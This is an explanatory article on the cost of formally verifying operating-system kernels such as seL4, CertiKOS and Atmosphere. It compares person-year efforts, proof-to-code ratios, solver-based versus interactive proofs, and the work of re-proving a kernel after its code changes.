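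Its successor, Verisoft XT, switched to an automated prover and to industrial code, including Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. According to Li and colleagues, the project verified 20% of Hyper-V's code but did not prove security properties for the whole system. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, who worked on a microkernel in the same project, argue that the effort due to size does not by itself explain why such verification remains rare.

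### How the efforts compare

The table gives the size of each kernel's verified code and proof. Where possible, it separates the effort spent on the kernel from the effort spent on tools and earlier work.

| Kernel | Main property proved | Lines of verified code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | C code matches specification | 7,500 | 165,000 | 11, plus 9 for tools and libraries |
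| mCertiKOS-hyp | C and assembly match specification | 3,000 | | 1.1 |
| mC2 | The same on several cores; system calls return | 6,500 | 95,000, new work only | 2, plus about 2 for earlier kernels and proofs |
| SeKVM | Virtual machines' data stays confidential and intact | 3,800 | 32,700 | 2, plus 1 for restructuring KVM |
| µC/OS-II | Main system calls match specification | 1,316 | 216,000 | 1.5, plus 4 for the framework |
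| Verisoft kernel | Programs run as if on separate virtual machines | about 3,000 (VAMOS only) | | |

Verisoft's kernel is the only one of the six without its own effort figure, because the 30 person-years cover the whole system. The proof sizes are a poor basis for comparing the kernels because they include different kinds of material.

Verisoft's total is the highest because it includes a processor and a compiler, and SeKVM's is the lowest because its proof covers only a small core of a very large system. SeKVM's proof still establishes a stronger security property than mC2 has, since there is no proof that the data in mC2's virtual machines stays confidential.

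Reuse explains much of the remaining difference. Excluding the work of building its framework, the µC/OS-II team verified almost 900 lines of code per person-year. The seL4 team verified about 700, excluding work on tools and libraries. Including that work lowers the rates to about 240 for µC/OS-II and 375 for seL4. SeKVM's rate of 1,900 lines was helped by methods that the CertiKOS group had already developed.

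mCertiKOS-hyp has the highest rate, nearly 2,800 lines per person-year, and here the simpler kernel matters. Its scheduler switches threads only when they give up the processor voluntarily. Its layers cover memory, threads, processes, virtualisation and traps, but not capabilities, which feature in some of seL4's most laborious invariants. seL4's developers also put more emphasis on speed: according to Reid, it passes messages between programs 50 to 100% faster than mC2.

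Gu and colleagues suggest that seL4 also took 11 person-years because its specifications are not divided into layers and therefore needed more complex invariants. The relatively small effort needed for the CertiKOS variants supports this. But none of these teams verified the same kernel with and without layers, and Shao's group had more than 15 years of experience in kernels, specifications and programming languages. It is therefore unknown how much of the reduction in effort comes from the layers.

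## How much effort do automated provers and simpler designs save?

A solver can find most of the proof steps that the seL4 and CertiKOS teams wrote by hand. Teams that use solvers have verified small kernels in as little as nine person-months. But they also designed those kernels to suit the solver, so the saving comes from both the solver and the simpler design.

### From annotations to formulas

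Suppose a kernel clears a page of memory before giving it to another program. The page has n words, a[0] to a[n − 1]. A loop starts with i = 0, and as long as i < n it sets a[i] to zero and adds 1 to i. The programmer annotates the code with three conditions:

- The precondition must hold at the start: the page has n words and the kernel may write to them.
- The postcondition must hold at the end: a[j] = 0 for every j from 0 to n − 1.
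- The loop invariant must hold before and after every pass through the loop: a[j] = 0 for every j from 0 to i − 1.

A tool then turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas. Apart from the check that every write stays within the page, there are three:

1. The loop invariant holds when i = 0.
2. If the loop invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after one more pass.
3. If the loop invariant holds and i ≥ n, the postcondition holds.

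An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that would make a formula false. It proves the formula if it can rule them all out, and if it finds some, the programmer gets a concrete case in which the code fails.

A person proving by hand that the invariant still holds after a pass through the loop would consider two cases. If j < i, the word was already zero and the loop did not touch it, and if j = i, the loop has just cleared it. The solver finds this argument automatically, so the programmer writes only the code and the annotations. A proof assistant can also automate an example this small, but in a kernel such steps add up to tens of thousands of lines of proof.

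People still have to find the loop invariants. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, users also have to state and prove intermediate results when the solver gets stuck. Leino (2017), in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny*, compares these hints to the type declarations that a type checker needs.

The number of hints the solver needs depends on the data structure. *Verus* (2023) introduces a verifier for the programming language Rust and gives the sizes of several small examples. A resizable array needed four lines of proof for 41 lines of code, while a compact form of doubly linked list needed 118 for 151. Verus checks each loop and module separately to keep the solver fast. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Proof Synthesis in Rust* (2023), programmers must therefore write more annotations than in Dafny.

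### Verve and Ironclad

Jean Yang and Chris Hawblitzel designed, built and verified the operating system Verve in nine person-months. As they explain in *Safe to the Last Instruction*, they kept the part that needed annotations, the Nucleus, very small. It has about 1,400 x86 instructions, with two to three lines of annotation per statement, and it manages memory, switches between threads and accesses devices. Boogie generates formulas from the annotated code, and Microsoft's solver Z3 checks them.

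The rest of the kernel and all applications are written in C#. A type checker confirms, without further annotations, that this code never misuses memory, but not that the code is correct. A scheduler bug could leave a thread waiting forever, though it could not corrupt another program's data.

Verve relies on type safety rather than separate address spaces to keep programs apart, so it cannot safely run ordinary C programs. It also uses only one processor. No Nucleus function may wait for an event. Interrupts stay off while a Nucleus function runs, even during garbage collection, when the system searches memory for objects that no program still needs.

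Comparing Verve's nine person-months with seL4's 11 person-years greatly exaggerates how much work the solver saved, because the seL4 team verified 7,500 lines of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. The speed of later changes is better evidence. Checking the whole Nucleus took 272 seconds, so when Yang and Hawblitzel redesigned its functions halfway through the project, they could adjust the invariants and rerun the solver. Such changes took days instead of months. Adding support for a large class of hardware devices later took about two more person-months.

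Verve violated its safety guarantees twice when it ran, both times because of software outside the proof. One cause was an unverified C++ debugging component, and the other was a linking problem that removed information the garbage collector needed.

Ironclad, a 2014 project by Hawblitzel and others, took about three person-years. It reused Verve's kernel, so most of the effort went into cryptographic libraries, device drivers and four applications. The figure is therefore closer to the cost of verified software on top of a kernel than to the cost of a kernel. The team restricted itself to writing its new code in Dafny instead of reusing existing libraries.

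### Hyperkernel and Serval

Hyperkernel's programmers write no loop invariants. To build the kernel, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) redesigned the interface of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, so that every system call finishes within a small, fixed number of steps. The verifier can then turn a call's complete code into a formula.

The Unix call *dup*, for example, had to change. It gives a program a second number for a file it already has open, and Unix requires this to be the lowest unused number. The kernel therefore has to search a table, and the search takes longer as the table grows. In Hyperkernel, the program chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free. Memory works the same way, with the program naming the page it wants and the kernel checking whether that page is available.

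This moves some of the work into unverified libraries. Nelson and colleagues examined eight bugs that xv6's developers had fixed in 2016 and 2017. Hyperkernel's verifier and other checks would have prevented five. The other three were in code that loads programs, which Hyperkernel leaves to the libraries, where such a bug can still break a program but can't harm the kernel.

The project took several researchers about a year. They spent most of it trying out designs, including an abandoned version in Rust. Once their libraries were ready, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour, as long as the high-level properties, such as the rule that a process can write only to its own pages, did not change. Checking the more detailed specification against these properties also exposed three bugs in it.

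Beyond its finite interface, Hyperkernel is also restricted to one processor and supports neither threads nor memory shared between processes. It uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate the kernel from its programs, which simplifies reasoning about memory but slows system calls. A minimal call takes 490 processor cycles, compared with 125 on Linux. The proof also does not rule out the scheduler leaving a process waiting forever.

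Serval, a later framework, makes it easier to build such verifiers. A developer writes an interpreter for a processor's instructions, and Serval runs it with symbols in place of concrete values to produce formulas for the solver. In *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (2019), Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues applied Serval to CertiKOS and to Komodo, a small monitor that protects selected programs from the rest of the system. Other teams had verified these systems using Coq and Dafny.

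According to the dissertation *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*, however, the Serval team changed the interfaces of both existing systems, partly to make automated verification possible. Serval also revealed 18 new bugs in unverified software, specifically another security monitor and compilers inside the Linux kernel, and the developers fixed all of them.

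### Atmosphere

Hyperkernel avoids data structures that can grow without limit, or checks what it reads from them. Atmosphere, a microkernel from the University of Utah, uses linked lists and trees of any size, and its developers proved with Verus that it handles them correctly.

Verus makes this easier by attaching a permission to each pointer. The permission exists only in the proof, so it adds no overhead when the kernel runs. Code can follow a pointer only if it holds the matching permission, and Rust's ownership rules prevent it from copying one. This removes much of the work that seL4's invariants required, because a type check is enough to establish that a function without permission for a thread's record cannot change it.

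Trees remain a problem because solvers are poor at induction. Atmosphere groups processes into containers, which can create further containers to any depth. Each container has a path, the list of containers above it. The natural definition of a child's path is its parent's path plus the parent. To use this definition, a solver has to work through the tree level by level, and it can only get through a limited number of levels.

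Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atmosphere*, instead keep the permissions for all containers in one flat table. This lets them state the invariant for every container directly:

*If container b is at depth d on the path of container c, then the first d entries of c's path are the path of b.*

The solver can check this without induction. The same approach shortened the proof about page tables, which translate memory addresses. Atmosphere needed about 30 lines to prove that adding an entry leaves the others unchanged. NrOS, another Rust kernel whose developers used Verus, needed around 200 because its permissions are nested.

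The developers wrote three versions of the kernel, including a simple one to learn Verus. They give the total effort as roughly 2.5 person-years in one place and two in another, with 14 to 18 person-months for the verified code. The rest went into drivers, start-up code and benchmarks. A modern laptop checks the whole proof in under 20 seconds.

Two restrictions kept the proof manageable. The whole kernel runs under one global lock, with interrupts off. The only way to take resources back from a container is to terminate it, whereas seL4 can withdraw individual rights.

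About 3,000 lines of Atmosphere's Rust code, which control hardware and start the system, are unverified. The verified code is about twice that size. The proof also relies on Verus, Z3 and the Rust compiler being correct. The same method may work for boot code, since Gordon and colleagues (2025) used Verus to verify a key property of an existing Rust bootloader. Atmosphere's proof that containers cannot influence one another covers one arrangement, in which two untrusted containers communicate only with a verified third one. It excludes timing channels, and the global lock can create one because a long system call by one program delays the others.

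### Why a small edit can break a solver proof

A solver can fail to prove a formula that is true. Formulas about every element of an array or every thread in the system are undecidable in general once they involve arithmetic, so Z3 relies on rules of thumb, and on hints called triggers, to choose which elements to consider. Editing the code changes the formula, which can change how Z3 searches for a proof. A proof that used to take a second may then time out, even though the code is still correct.

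An interactive proof can also break after an edit, but its script records the steps, so whoever repairs it can see which one fails. When a solver runs out of time, the programmer often has to guess which hint is missing.

Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, later started the proof assistant Lean. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers, who promote a competing method, described solver proofs of whole programs as too brittle because minor code edits broke them. The results from Hyperkernel show that careful design can limit the problem. Nelson and colleagues repeated Hyperkernel's proof with a version of Z3 from each month between January 2016 and July 2017. No version reported a false error, and the running time was mostly stable, with occasional jumps after changes to the solver. It helps that Hyperkernel uses few "for every" formulas.

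Atmosphere hides the invariants of a data structure from code that does not change its structure, so that the solver has fewer facts to search through. VeriSMo, a verified security module for virtual machines, instead gives the solver more time. This leaves less proof to write, but a full check on one thread takes 61 minutes, compared with three and a half for Atmosphere.

### Could a solver verify seL4?

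In April 2025, Heiser wrote on his blog, microkerneldude, that automated verification of anything as complex as seL4 had "a snowball's chance in hell" in the near future. He argued that solvers take little effort to use where they work, but can handle only fairly simple specifications. Almost everything in seL4 depends on almost everything else, so the verifiers could not divide the kernel into parts that a solver could handle. He also wrote that every supposedly similar but simpler kernel he had seen gave up generality or speed.

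Atmosphere appeared six months later and is the strongest evidence against him. The table compares it with the other solver-based systems but gives no separate figure for Serval, which is a framework.

| System | Verified code | Lines of specification and proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verve's Nucleus | 1,400 instructions | about 4,000 | 0.75 person-years, for all of Verve |
| Ironclad | 7,000 lines | 36,500 | 3 person-years |
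| Hyperkernel | 7,400 lines | 1,300 | several researchers for about a year |
| Atmosphere | 6,000 lines | 20,100 | 1.2 to 1.5 person-years |

Atmosphere's team wrote and verified 4,000 to 5,200 lines per person-year. seL4's team verified about 700 (7,500 lines in 11 person-years), not counting time spent on tools or on writing the kernel. Atmosphere's rate is about six to eight times as high, slightly more than the factor of five by which Heiser roughly estimates solvers reduce effort when they work.

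But the solver explains only part of the saving. The Yale group reached nearly 2,800 lines per person-year with interactive proofs on mCertiKOS-hyp, which is also a simpler kernel than seL4. Atmosphere's rate is less than twice that. Its system call specification has 2,900 lines, while seL4's abstract specification has 4,900. If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, as Heiser argues, a kernel like Atmosphere would have taken about four person-years at seL4's rate. This suggests that Atmosphere took about a third of the effort, though the two specifications are in different languages, so their line counts are only roughly comparable.

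Atmosphere did not give up speed. Sending a message and receiving a reply takes 1,058 cycles, compared with 1,026 on seL4. Its global lock is not a concession compared with seL4 either, because seL4's multicore version has no proof.

Atmosphere gave up some generality, as Heiser would expect. In seL4, a program can revoke a capability and every capability derived from it, which may require the kernel to work through a structure of any size. Nelson and colleagues wrote that Hyperkernel's method could not easily handle this operation, and Atmosphere leaves it out too. Chen and colleagues defend the omission on the grounds that a verified program can then count on keeping its memory. But a container can pass memory to another container outside its control, and terminating the first container does not then return that memory to its parent. System designers have to prevent this with trusted or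 verified intermediaries.

Heiser's prediction therefore still holds, but more narrowly than his wording implies. In 2017, automation required a kernel interface without unbounded loops. By 2025, a solver could handle trees and linked lists of any size in a microkernel that runs about as fast as seL4. Revocation is the most obvious feature left to try, and it would be a demanding test because it affects many of the kernel's data structures at once.

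### LionsOS

Heiser's group has kept seL4's interactive proof and uses simpler designs for the software that runs on it. LionsOS, its operating system for embedded devices such as drones and medical equipment, divides drivers and other services into many small components. seL4 isolates these from each other, so verifiers could prove each one correct on its own. In *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025) expect this to greatly reduce the effort of proof, because effort grows faster than specification size and solvers work best on small modules.

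The network driver, for example, only translates between a particular network card and a standard interface. It passes along the addresses of packets but has no access to their contents. A separate component shares the card among several programs, using a simple rule, such as letting them take turns, when they want to send more than the card can handle.

Developers choose or rewrite such rules for each product instead of building one policy that suits every use. Heiser and colleagues contrast this with Linux, whose scheduler grew from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to over 30,000. The drawback is that developers must fix the set of components when they configure the system, though they can still update a component or load a program into a reserved place later. The design is not meant for cloud servers or smartphones.

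LionsOS is divided so finely that it constantly switches between components, and each switch takes 400 to 600 cycles. In the group's tests, it was still faster than Linux on workloads dominated by such switches.

The expected saving is still a forecast, because Heiser and colleagues left verification of LionsOS itself out of their 2025 work. The existing proofs cover only the seL4 kernel, so they support the isolation between components but not the correctness of the drivers or other services. The version of seL4 that also guarantees programs their share of processor time was still being verified.

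The engineering company DornerWorks is also trying to extend verification to programs that run on seL4. *Rust-based Drivers & Verified Rust Applications on seL4* (VanVossen, 2025) describes a tool that takes a model of the system and generates the code that connects its programs. Developers then write the programs in Rust and use Verus to verify them.

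## What does a proof-to-code ratio tell you?

Papers on verified kernels often compare systems by their proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof divided by the number of lines of verified code. In an April 2025 post on microkerneldude, Heiser calls this ratio meaningless, mainly because it ignores what each team proved. He reprints a comparison from a recent paper, which he leaves anonymous because the practice is so common. The paper gives ratios of 20 for seL4, 15 for CertiKOS and 5 for Ironclad, whose developers used a solver. These figures make newer methods appear to need less proof per line of code than seL4 did.

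### One program, several specifications

Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of integers. A specification might require that:

1. the result is a list of integers;
2. the result is as long as the input;
3. no element of the result is smaller than the one before it;
4. every element of the result occurs in the input;
5. every integer occurs as often in the result as in the input.

A function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, meets the first three conditions without sorting anything. The fourth condition rules it out but still allows a function that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1], which the fifth excludes.

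Verifiers can prove stronger conditions about a correct sorting function without changing its code, but the proof gets longer. They might prove only that the function leaves the elements in order, or also that no step loses or duplicates a number. Suppose the function has 20 lines, and the stronger condition lengthens the proof from 40 lines to 200. The proof-to-code ratio then rises from 2 to 10, although the longer proof is much more useful.

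The ratio can also change when the specification stays the same. Correct sorting algorithms all meet the same five conditions but vary in length. A longer program may need a longer proof, especially in interactive work, but not necessarily a proportionally longer one. If the proof grows more slowly than the code, the longer program has a better ratio.

seL4's own ratio has risen in the way the sorting example suggests. The original refinement proofs have about 19 lines for each line of code. By 2014, the team had added the security proofs and other results, and the survey *QED at Large* (2020) gives a total of 480,000 lines of specification and proof. That is about 50 lines for each line of code, for a kernel that still had fewer than 10,000 lines.

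### Dividing by the specification instead

For a fairer comparison, Heiser obtained the size of each specification as well. The table gives sizes in thousands of lines.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Proof-to-specification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.3 | 14 |
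| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.7 | 9.4 |

seL4 has the most proof per line of code, but CertiKOS has twice as much as seL4 per line of specification. SeKVM and Ironclad stay in third and fourth place. The order changes only because of CertiKOS, whose specification is about a fifth the size of its code. In the other three systems it is about half.

The result therefore depends on what counts as specification. Heiser's figure for seL4 covers only the abstract specification, not the 13,000 lines of the executable one. He also seems to have counted only the top level for the other two interactively proved systems, since mC2's developers report about 5,200 lines of new specifications and SeKVM's developers report 6,000. Including the intermediate specifications lowers the ratios to about 18 for CertiKOS, 9 for seL4 and 4 for SeKVM. The order stays the same, but each ratio is a little over a quarter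 of its previous value.

The 95,000 lines of CertiKOS proof exclude the earlier single-core proof, while the 6,500 lines of code cover the whole kernel. Including the earlier proof would raise both ratios.

Heiser also objects to using ratios at all, because a ratio is only informative if the two quantities grow in proportion. Mathematical texts may meet this condition. Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* compares three examples of ordinary mathematical writing with their full formal translations and finds that each translation is about four times as long. Both versions contain the same argument, so a text twice as long should have a translation about twice as long. A program does not contain the argument for its own correctness, so the length of its proof may not grow in proportion to the length of its code.

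### How proofs grow

Researchers from the seL4 group have studied how proof size relates to effort and to the size of what is being proved. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) brings the results together.

Effort is linearly related to proof size. Staples and colleagues compared the person-weeks spent on six seL4 proofs and three specifications with their final length, and a straight line accounted for 91% of the variation. They also compared the reported effort for 24 individual contributions with the total size of the changes to the proof files. A straight line accounted for 93% of that variation, but its slope was quite different, probably in part because the second count includes lines that people later replaced.

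Proof size grows faster than the size of the statement to be proved. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, examines large Isabelle projects, and Matichuk's *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018) describes the analysis in full. The analysis covers 15,018 lemmas (proved intermediate results) and more than 215,000 lines of proof from six projects. Four are parts of the seL4 verification: the invariants of the abstract specification, the refinement proof between the two specifications, integrity and confidentiality. The other two concern a dialect of Java and a program that solves logic problems.

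The size of a lemma's statement is the number of different definitions needed to express it, including the definitions those rely on. A one-line lemma that mentions seL4's abstract specification therefore has a very large statement size. The size of a lemma's proof counts its own lines and those in the proofs of all the lemmas it depends on within the same project, each counted once. For example, a three-line proof that uses one lemma with an 11-line proof has a size of 14.

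For each project, Matichuk fitted a curve of the form

*P = aS² + bS + c,*

where S is the size of the statement and P the size of the proof. The curve accounted for 85% of the variation among the lemmas about seL4's invariants, but only 15% among those for confidentiality. Many of the confidentiality lemmas mentioned the whole abstract specification although they stated something much more general. Matichuk therefore calculated an idealised size, which leaves out any definition that the proof never uses. With this measure, the curve accounted for 73% to 94% of the variation in the four seL4 projects, and for 69% and 80% in the other two. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted much worse, and adding a cubic term barely helped.

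The square arises because a new kernel feature usually adds both code and invariants. If verifiers have to check n properties against k lines of code, the work grows with n × k. Matichuk notes that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and over 500,000 lines of proof, and expects a system of 100,000 lines to need tens of millions of lines of proof.

A curve fitted to one project's proofs gives only a rough estimate for another's. The main theorem about seL4's invariants has an idealised size of 949 definitions and took 32,214 lines to prove. The main integrity theorem is slightly larger, at 1,083 definitions, and the curve for the invariants would have predicted about 46,000 lines. It took only 8,116, because its proof could use the invariants that the team had already established.

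The number of lemmas also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A lemma's proof size includes the proofs of the lemmas it depends on, so the 15,018 data points overlap heavily. A project manager cannot use the idealised size to forecast the work, because it is known only once the proof is finished.

In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues applied the same method to a public collection of 215 Isabelle developments. The curve accounted for more than 70% of the variation in about 50 of them, and for between 50% and 70% in another 50. The rest fitted poorly or had too few lemmas. The best fits were mostly in software verification, which supports using the result for kernels. But among these, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, a factor of about 300. Blanchette and colleagues conclude that statement size alone cannot predict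 proof size.

### What splitting a specification would save

If the cost of a proof grows with the square of the specification, dividing a system into independent parts should make verification much cheaper. Heiser gives a short calculation. Let V be the cost of verifying a system whose specification has size S, so that

*V = cS²*

for some constant c. If the developers split the specification into k equal parts, each part has size S/k and costs

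*c(S/k)² = V/k².*

There are k parts, so the total is

*k × V/k² = V/k.*

For example, if seL4's 4,900 lines of specification were divided into ten parts of 490 lines, each part would need a hundredth of the original proof, or 1,650 lines. All ten would need 16,500 lines instead of 165,000.

Heiser stresses that this is a vast oversimplification. For one thing, real modules differ in size. If one contains half the specification, that module alone costs V/4, however finely the developers divide the rest.

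The parts also need more specification in total than the undivided system, because each part's specification has to include its assumptions about the others. If the total grows by a factor of g, the cost becomes g²V/k. Splitting a system into four parts therefore saves nothing if it doubles the amount of specification. The verifiers also have to prove that the parts together do what the whole system should.

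seL4 is a particularly bad candidate for splitting because its parts are so tightly connected. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left when you pull all the easy bits out". If the verifiers put the scheduler in a separate module, they would still have to specify everything that deleting a thread may do to its queues. Much of the work on global invariants would then return as work on the boundaries between modules.

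The CertiKOS and SeKVM teams divided their kernels into layers, but the sizes of their proofs show no clear reduction. Dividing the length of the proof by the square of the length of the specification, both in thousands of lines, gives 6.9 for seL4, 8.3 for SeKVM and 48 for CertiKOS. On this measure, seL4 needed the least proof, and the order is the same if the intermediate specifications are counted too.

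The layers may still have saved labour. The mC2 team produced its 95,000 lines in about two person-years, or 47,500 lines per person-year, compared with 15,000 for seL4, partly because mC2's developers generated some of their material semi-automatically. This difference in rates means that the linear relationship between effort and proof size, which Staples and colleagues found within one group, cannot be used to convert lines into person-years for another group.

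### How well the critique holds up

Heiser, who helped create seL4, prefers to compare proof size with the square of specification size. seL4 ranks first of the three interactively proved systems on that measure, but last by proof-to-code ratio. The studies of effort and proof growth also come largely from his research group. Blanchette and colleagues provide a partial check from outside, although one of them, Matichuk, was from that group.

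Heiser's sorting example is enough to show that nobody can judge a method by its proof-to-code ratio without knowing what the team proved. The claim that proof size should be compared with the square of specification size is much less secure. Matichuk counted definitions in lemmas within a project, whereas Heiser compares lines of specification across projects, tools and languages. Klein and colleagues write that more work is needed to show that these two measures of size correspond.

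Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems. His full comparison has six, including two unnamed systems written in Rust and verified with a solver. One of these has 500 lines of code and 600 of specification, yet needed 5,000 lines of proof. Relative to the square of its specification, that is more than seL4 or SeKVM needed. Heiser suspects that the linear and fixed parts of the proof effort make up a larger share in such a small system. That is plausible, but three solver-based systems are too few to distinguish this explanation from a failure of the quadratic rule.

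The rule may well fail for solvers, since all the evidence for it comes from interactive proof. Heiser admits this, but finds quadratic growth intuitive for solvers too. The amount of reasoning may grow that way, but people write only the part that the solver cannot find. Their annotations could therefore grow more slowly than the square until the system becomes too complex, when the solver might fail altogether.

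Heiser's estimate that solvers reduce the amount of proof by a factor of five is also uncertain. He bases it on lines drawn through a chart and does not claim they are good predictors. His figures suggest a smaller factor. Dividing the thousands of lines of proof by the square of the thousands of lines of specification gives 2.7 for Ironclad and about 2.1 for the larger Rust system. The values for seL4 and SeKVM are around three times as high.

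Fewer lines of proof do not necessarily mean less work. Ironclad's developers wrote about 11,000 lines of proof per person-year, fewer than seL4's team, although the three person-years spent on Ironclad also include writing the software. Annotations for a solver may take more thought per line than steps in an interactive proof, many of which are routine.

### When the ratio is useful, and what to publish instead

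Proof-to-code ratios have some meaning for comparisons within one project. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues isolated the code and specification behind each seL4 system call in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*. The lengths of the abstract specification and the C code had a correlation of 0.92. Function points, a standard way to estimate the size of software from its requirements, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the length of the C code. Within one kernel, code length is therefore a reasonable substitute for specification length.

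A team can use its own proof-to-code ratio to make a first estimate for a new feature if it uses the same tools and proves the same kind of property. The feature should also be small compared with the kernel, because the ratio will rise if proof grows faster than code. Comparing two methods by their ratios is reasonable when both teams prove the same properties of the same code, such as the same five conditions for one sorting function.

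Effort per line of code is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it has the same weakness. Klein and colleagues compared seL4 with BilbyFs, a file system written in Cogent. Cogent's compiler proves that the C code it generates is correct. Verification took 1.65 person-months per 100 lines of C for seL4 and 0.69 per 100 lines of Cogent for BilbyFs. That is 58% less, but they claim a reduction of only a third to a half. They had verified just two of the file system's main operations, and the others might have required further invariants.

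To make such comparisons possible, a paper should report at least:

- the size of the verified code, and which parts of the system have no proof;
- the size of the top-level specification, separately from any intermediate ones;
- the properties proved and the assumptions behind them;
- the size of the handwritten proof, separately from generated proof and reusable libraries;
- the person-months spent on tools, specification, code and proof.

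A breakdown of effort by feature would be more useful still. Klein and colleagues could not calculate the effort for each seL4 system call because nobody had recorded which proofs each engineer was working on. They recommend that new projects keep such records, and that managers revise their estimates as the proof progresses instead of relying on a formula from another project. *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* describes a planning method of this kind that needs no data from earlier, similar projects. It also reports a trial of the method during the verification of a separation kernel, a small kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart.

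## What does it cost to re-prove a kernel after its code changes?

A proof covers only one version of the code, so when developers change the kernel, verifiers have to repair every part of the proof that no longer holds. On seL4, these repairs have taken from a few days for a small optimisation to two person-years for a group of large features. The effort depends far more on how a change affects the kernel's invariants than on how many lines it changes.

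### How a change breaks a proof

A refinement proof contains a large number of lemmas about single functions. Each one relates a function to its counterpart in the layer above, and has roughly this form:

*If the two states correspond and condition P holds when the function starts, then every result of the function matches a possible result of its counterpart, and condition Q holds when it finishes.*

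The proof about a function relies on the lemmas about the functions it calls, but not on the proofs of those lemmas. If a developer makes a function faster without changing what it does, the verifiers have to prove its lemma again, but the proofs about its callers still work as long as its precondition P and postcondition Q stay the same.

If the new version of a function needs a stronger precondition P, its callers' proofs are affected too, because every caller has to guarantee the extra condition before the call. If a caller can't, the condition has to be added to the precondition in its own lemma, and the functions that call it must then guarantee it. A weaker postcondition Q causes similar trouble for callers that relied on the old guarantee.

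Some conditions concern data that the kernel keeps between system calls, such as the scheduler's queues. The verifiers have to turn these conditions into invariants and prove that every kernel operation preserves them.

One redesign of seL4's scheduler had effects at all these levels. Originally, a thread that stopped to wait for a message stayed in the queue of ready threads, because it would probably be able to run again soon. The scheduler removed waiting threads when it came across them. This saved time on average, but in the worst case the scheduler had to work through every thread in the system. The developers therefore changed the kernel so that the queue contains only threads that are ready to run. This affected the proof in three places:

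- **The scheduler:** The old code checked that each thread was ready, as the specification requires, while the new code relies on the queue. It therefore matches the specification only if the queue contains no waiting threads.
- **Code that calls the scheduler:** It has to guarantee this condition before every call.
- **The rest of the kernel:** The condition became a new invariant, so the verifiers had to prove that no operation leaves a waiting thread in the queue.

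According to the 2014 article by Klein and colleagues, the redesign affected almost every interaction with the scheduler, including message passing, and broke a few existing invariants. Re-proving the kernel took nine person-months.

Smaller scheduling changes can also affect several proofs. Before October 2019, seL4 always ran the full scheduler after a program changed a thread's priority. An optimisation then let it try switching directly to the right thread. This change required updates to both the access control proof and the proof about the C code (MiladKetabi, 2019, *proof update for SELFOUR-1187*).

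seL4's layers do contain some of the damage. The optimised message path mainly affected the C proof and left the design proof almost untouched. But the layers also mean that a change to the specification can break proofs even when the code stays the same, as happened when the team made the specification deterministic for the confidentiality proof.

### Four kinds of change

The 2010 version of *seL4* and the 2014 article describe four kinds of change, with the effort that re-verification took.

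| Change | Extent of the change | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | about a day's coding | 2 to 3 days |
| A call that combines existing calls | a day's design and coding | under a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code modified, another 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

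The team repeatedly made local optimisations that don't affect the kernel's observable behaviour, and found that re-proving the kernel always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Sometimes the proof led to simpler code. In one case, the verifiers used their knowledge of the invariants to reduce a patch of about 20 lines to a single line.

The new system call runs a short, fixed sequence of existing calls as one indivisible step. The team had already proved that each of these calls preserves the invariants, which probably explains why the new proof took less than a week.

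The main additions between the first version of the kernel and the final one were interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which took several person-months to design and write. Existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code required many new ones, and the verifiers had to prove these for the whole kernel. This proof work took about 32% of the time already spent on verification, roughly in line with the 37% increase in code. If effort grew with the square of code size, as the quadratic growth of proofs would suggest, the increase would have been 88%. The verifiers' growing experience may explain some of the difference.

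Reply capabilities were a much smaller addition, but they changed how existing features work. The kernel creates one whenever a program receives a message that needs an answer, and deletes it immediately after use. Until then, seL4 had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, because both operations are safe only if many preconditions hold. The verifiers had to prove these preconditions on many new paths through the code. Some did not hold, so they had to write special-case proofs or change an invariant, which meant proving the changed invariant again for the whole kernel.

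The proof work for reply capabilities took one person-year, which Klein and colleagues put at 17% of the original proof effort. One person-year is only 9% of the 11 that the two refinement proofs took, so they must be comparing it with a smaller total of about six person-years, probably the effort spent on the design proof before the change.

Both expensive changes came before the team finished the original proof in July 2009, so the 11 person-years probably include the 2.5 to 3 spent re-proving the kernel after them, about a quarter of the total. A team that settled its kernel's design before starting the proof might avoid much of this work, though seL4's developers found many of their design errors only through the proof.

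### Why line counts mislead

Adding reply capabilities required at least 0.2 person-years of re-proof for each percentage point of code changed, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for interrupts, page tables and address spaces. Reply capabilities were the smaller change but took at least five times as much work for their size. The comparison is rough because one percentage refers to the Haskell prototype and the other to the whole code base, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

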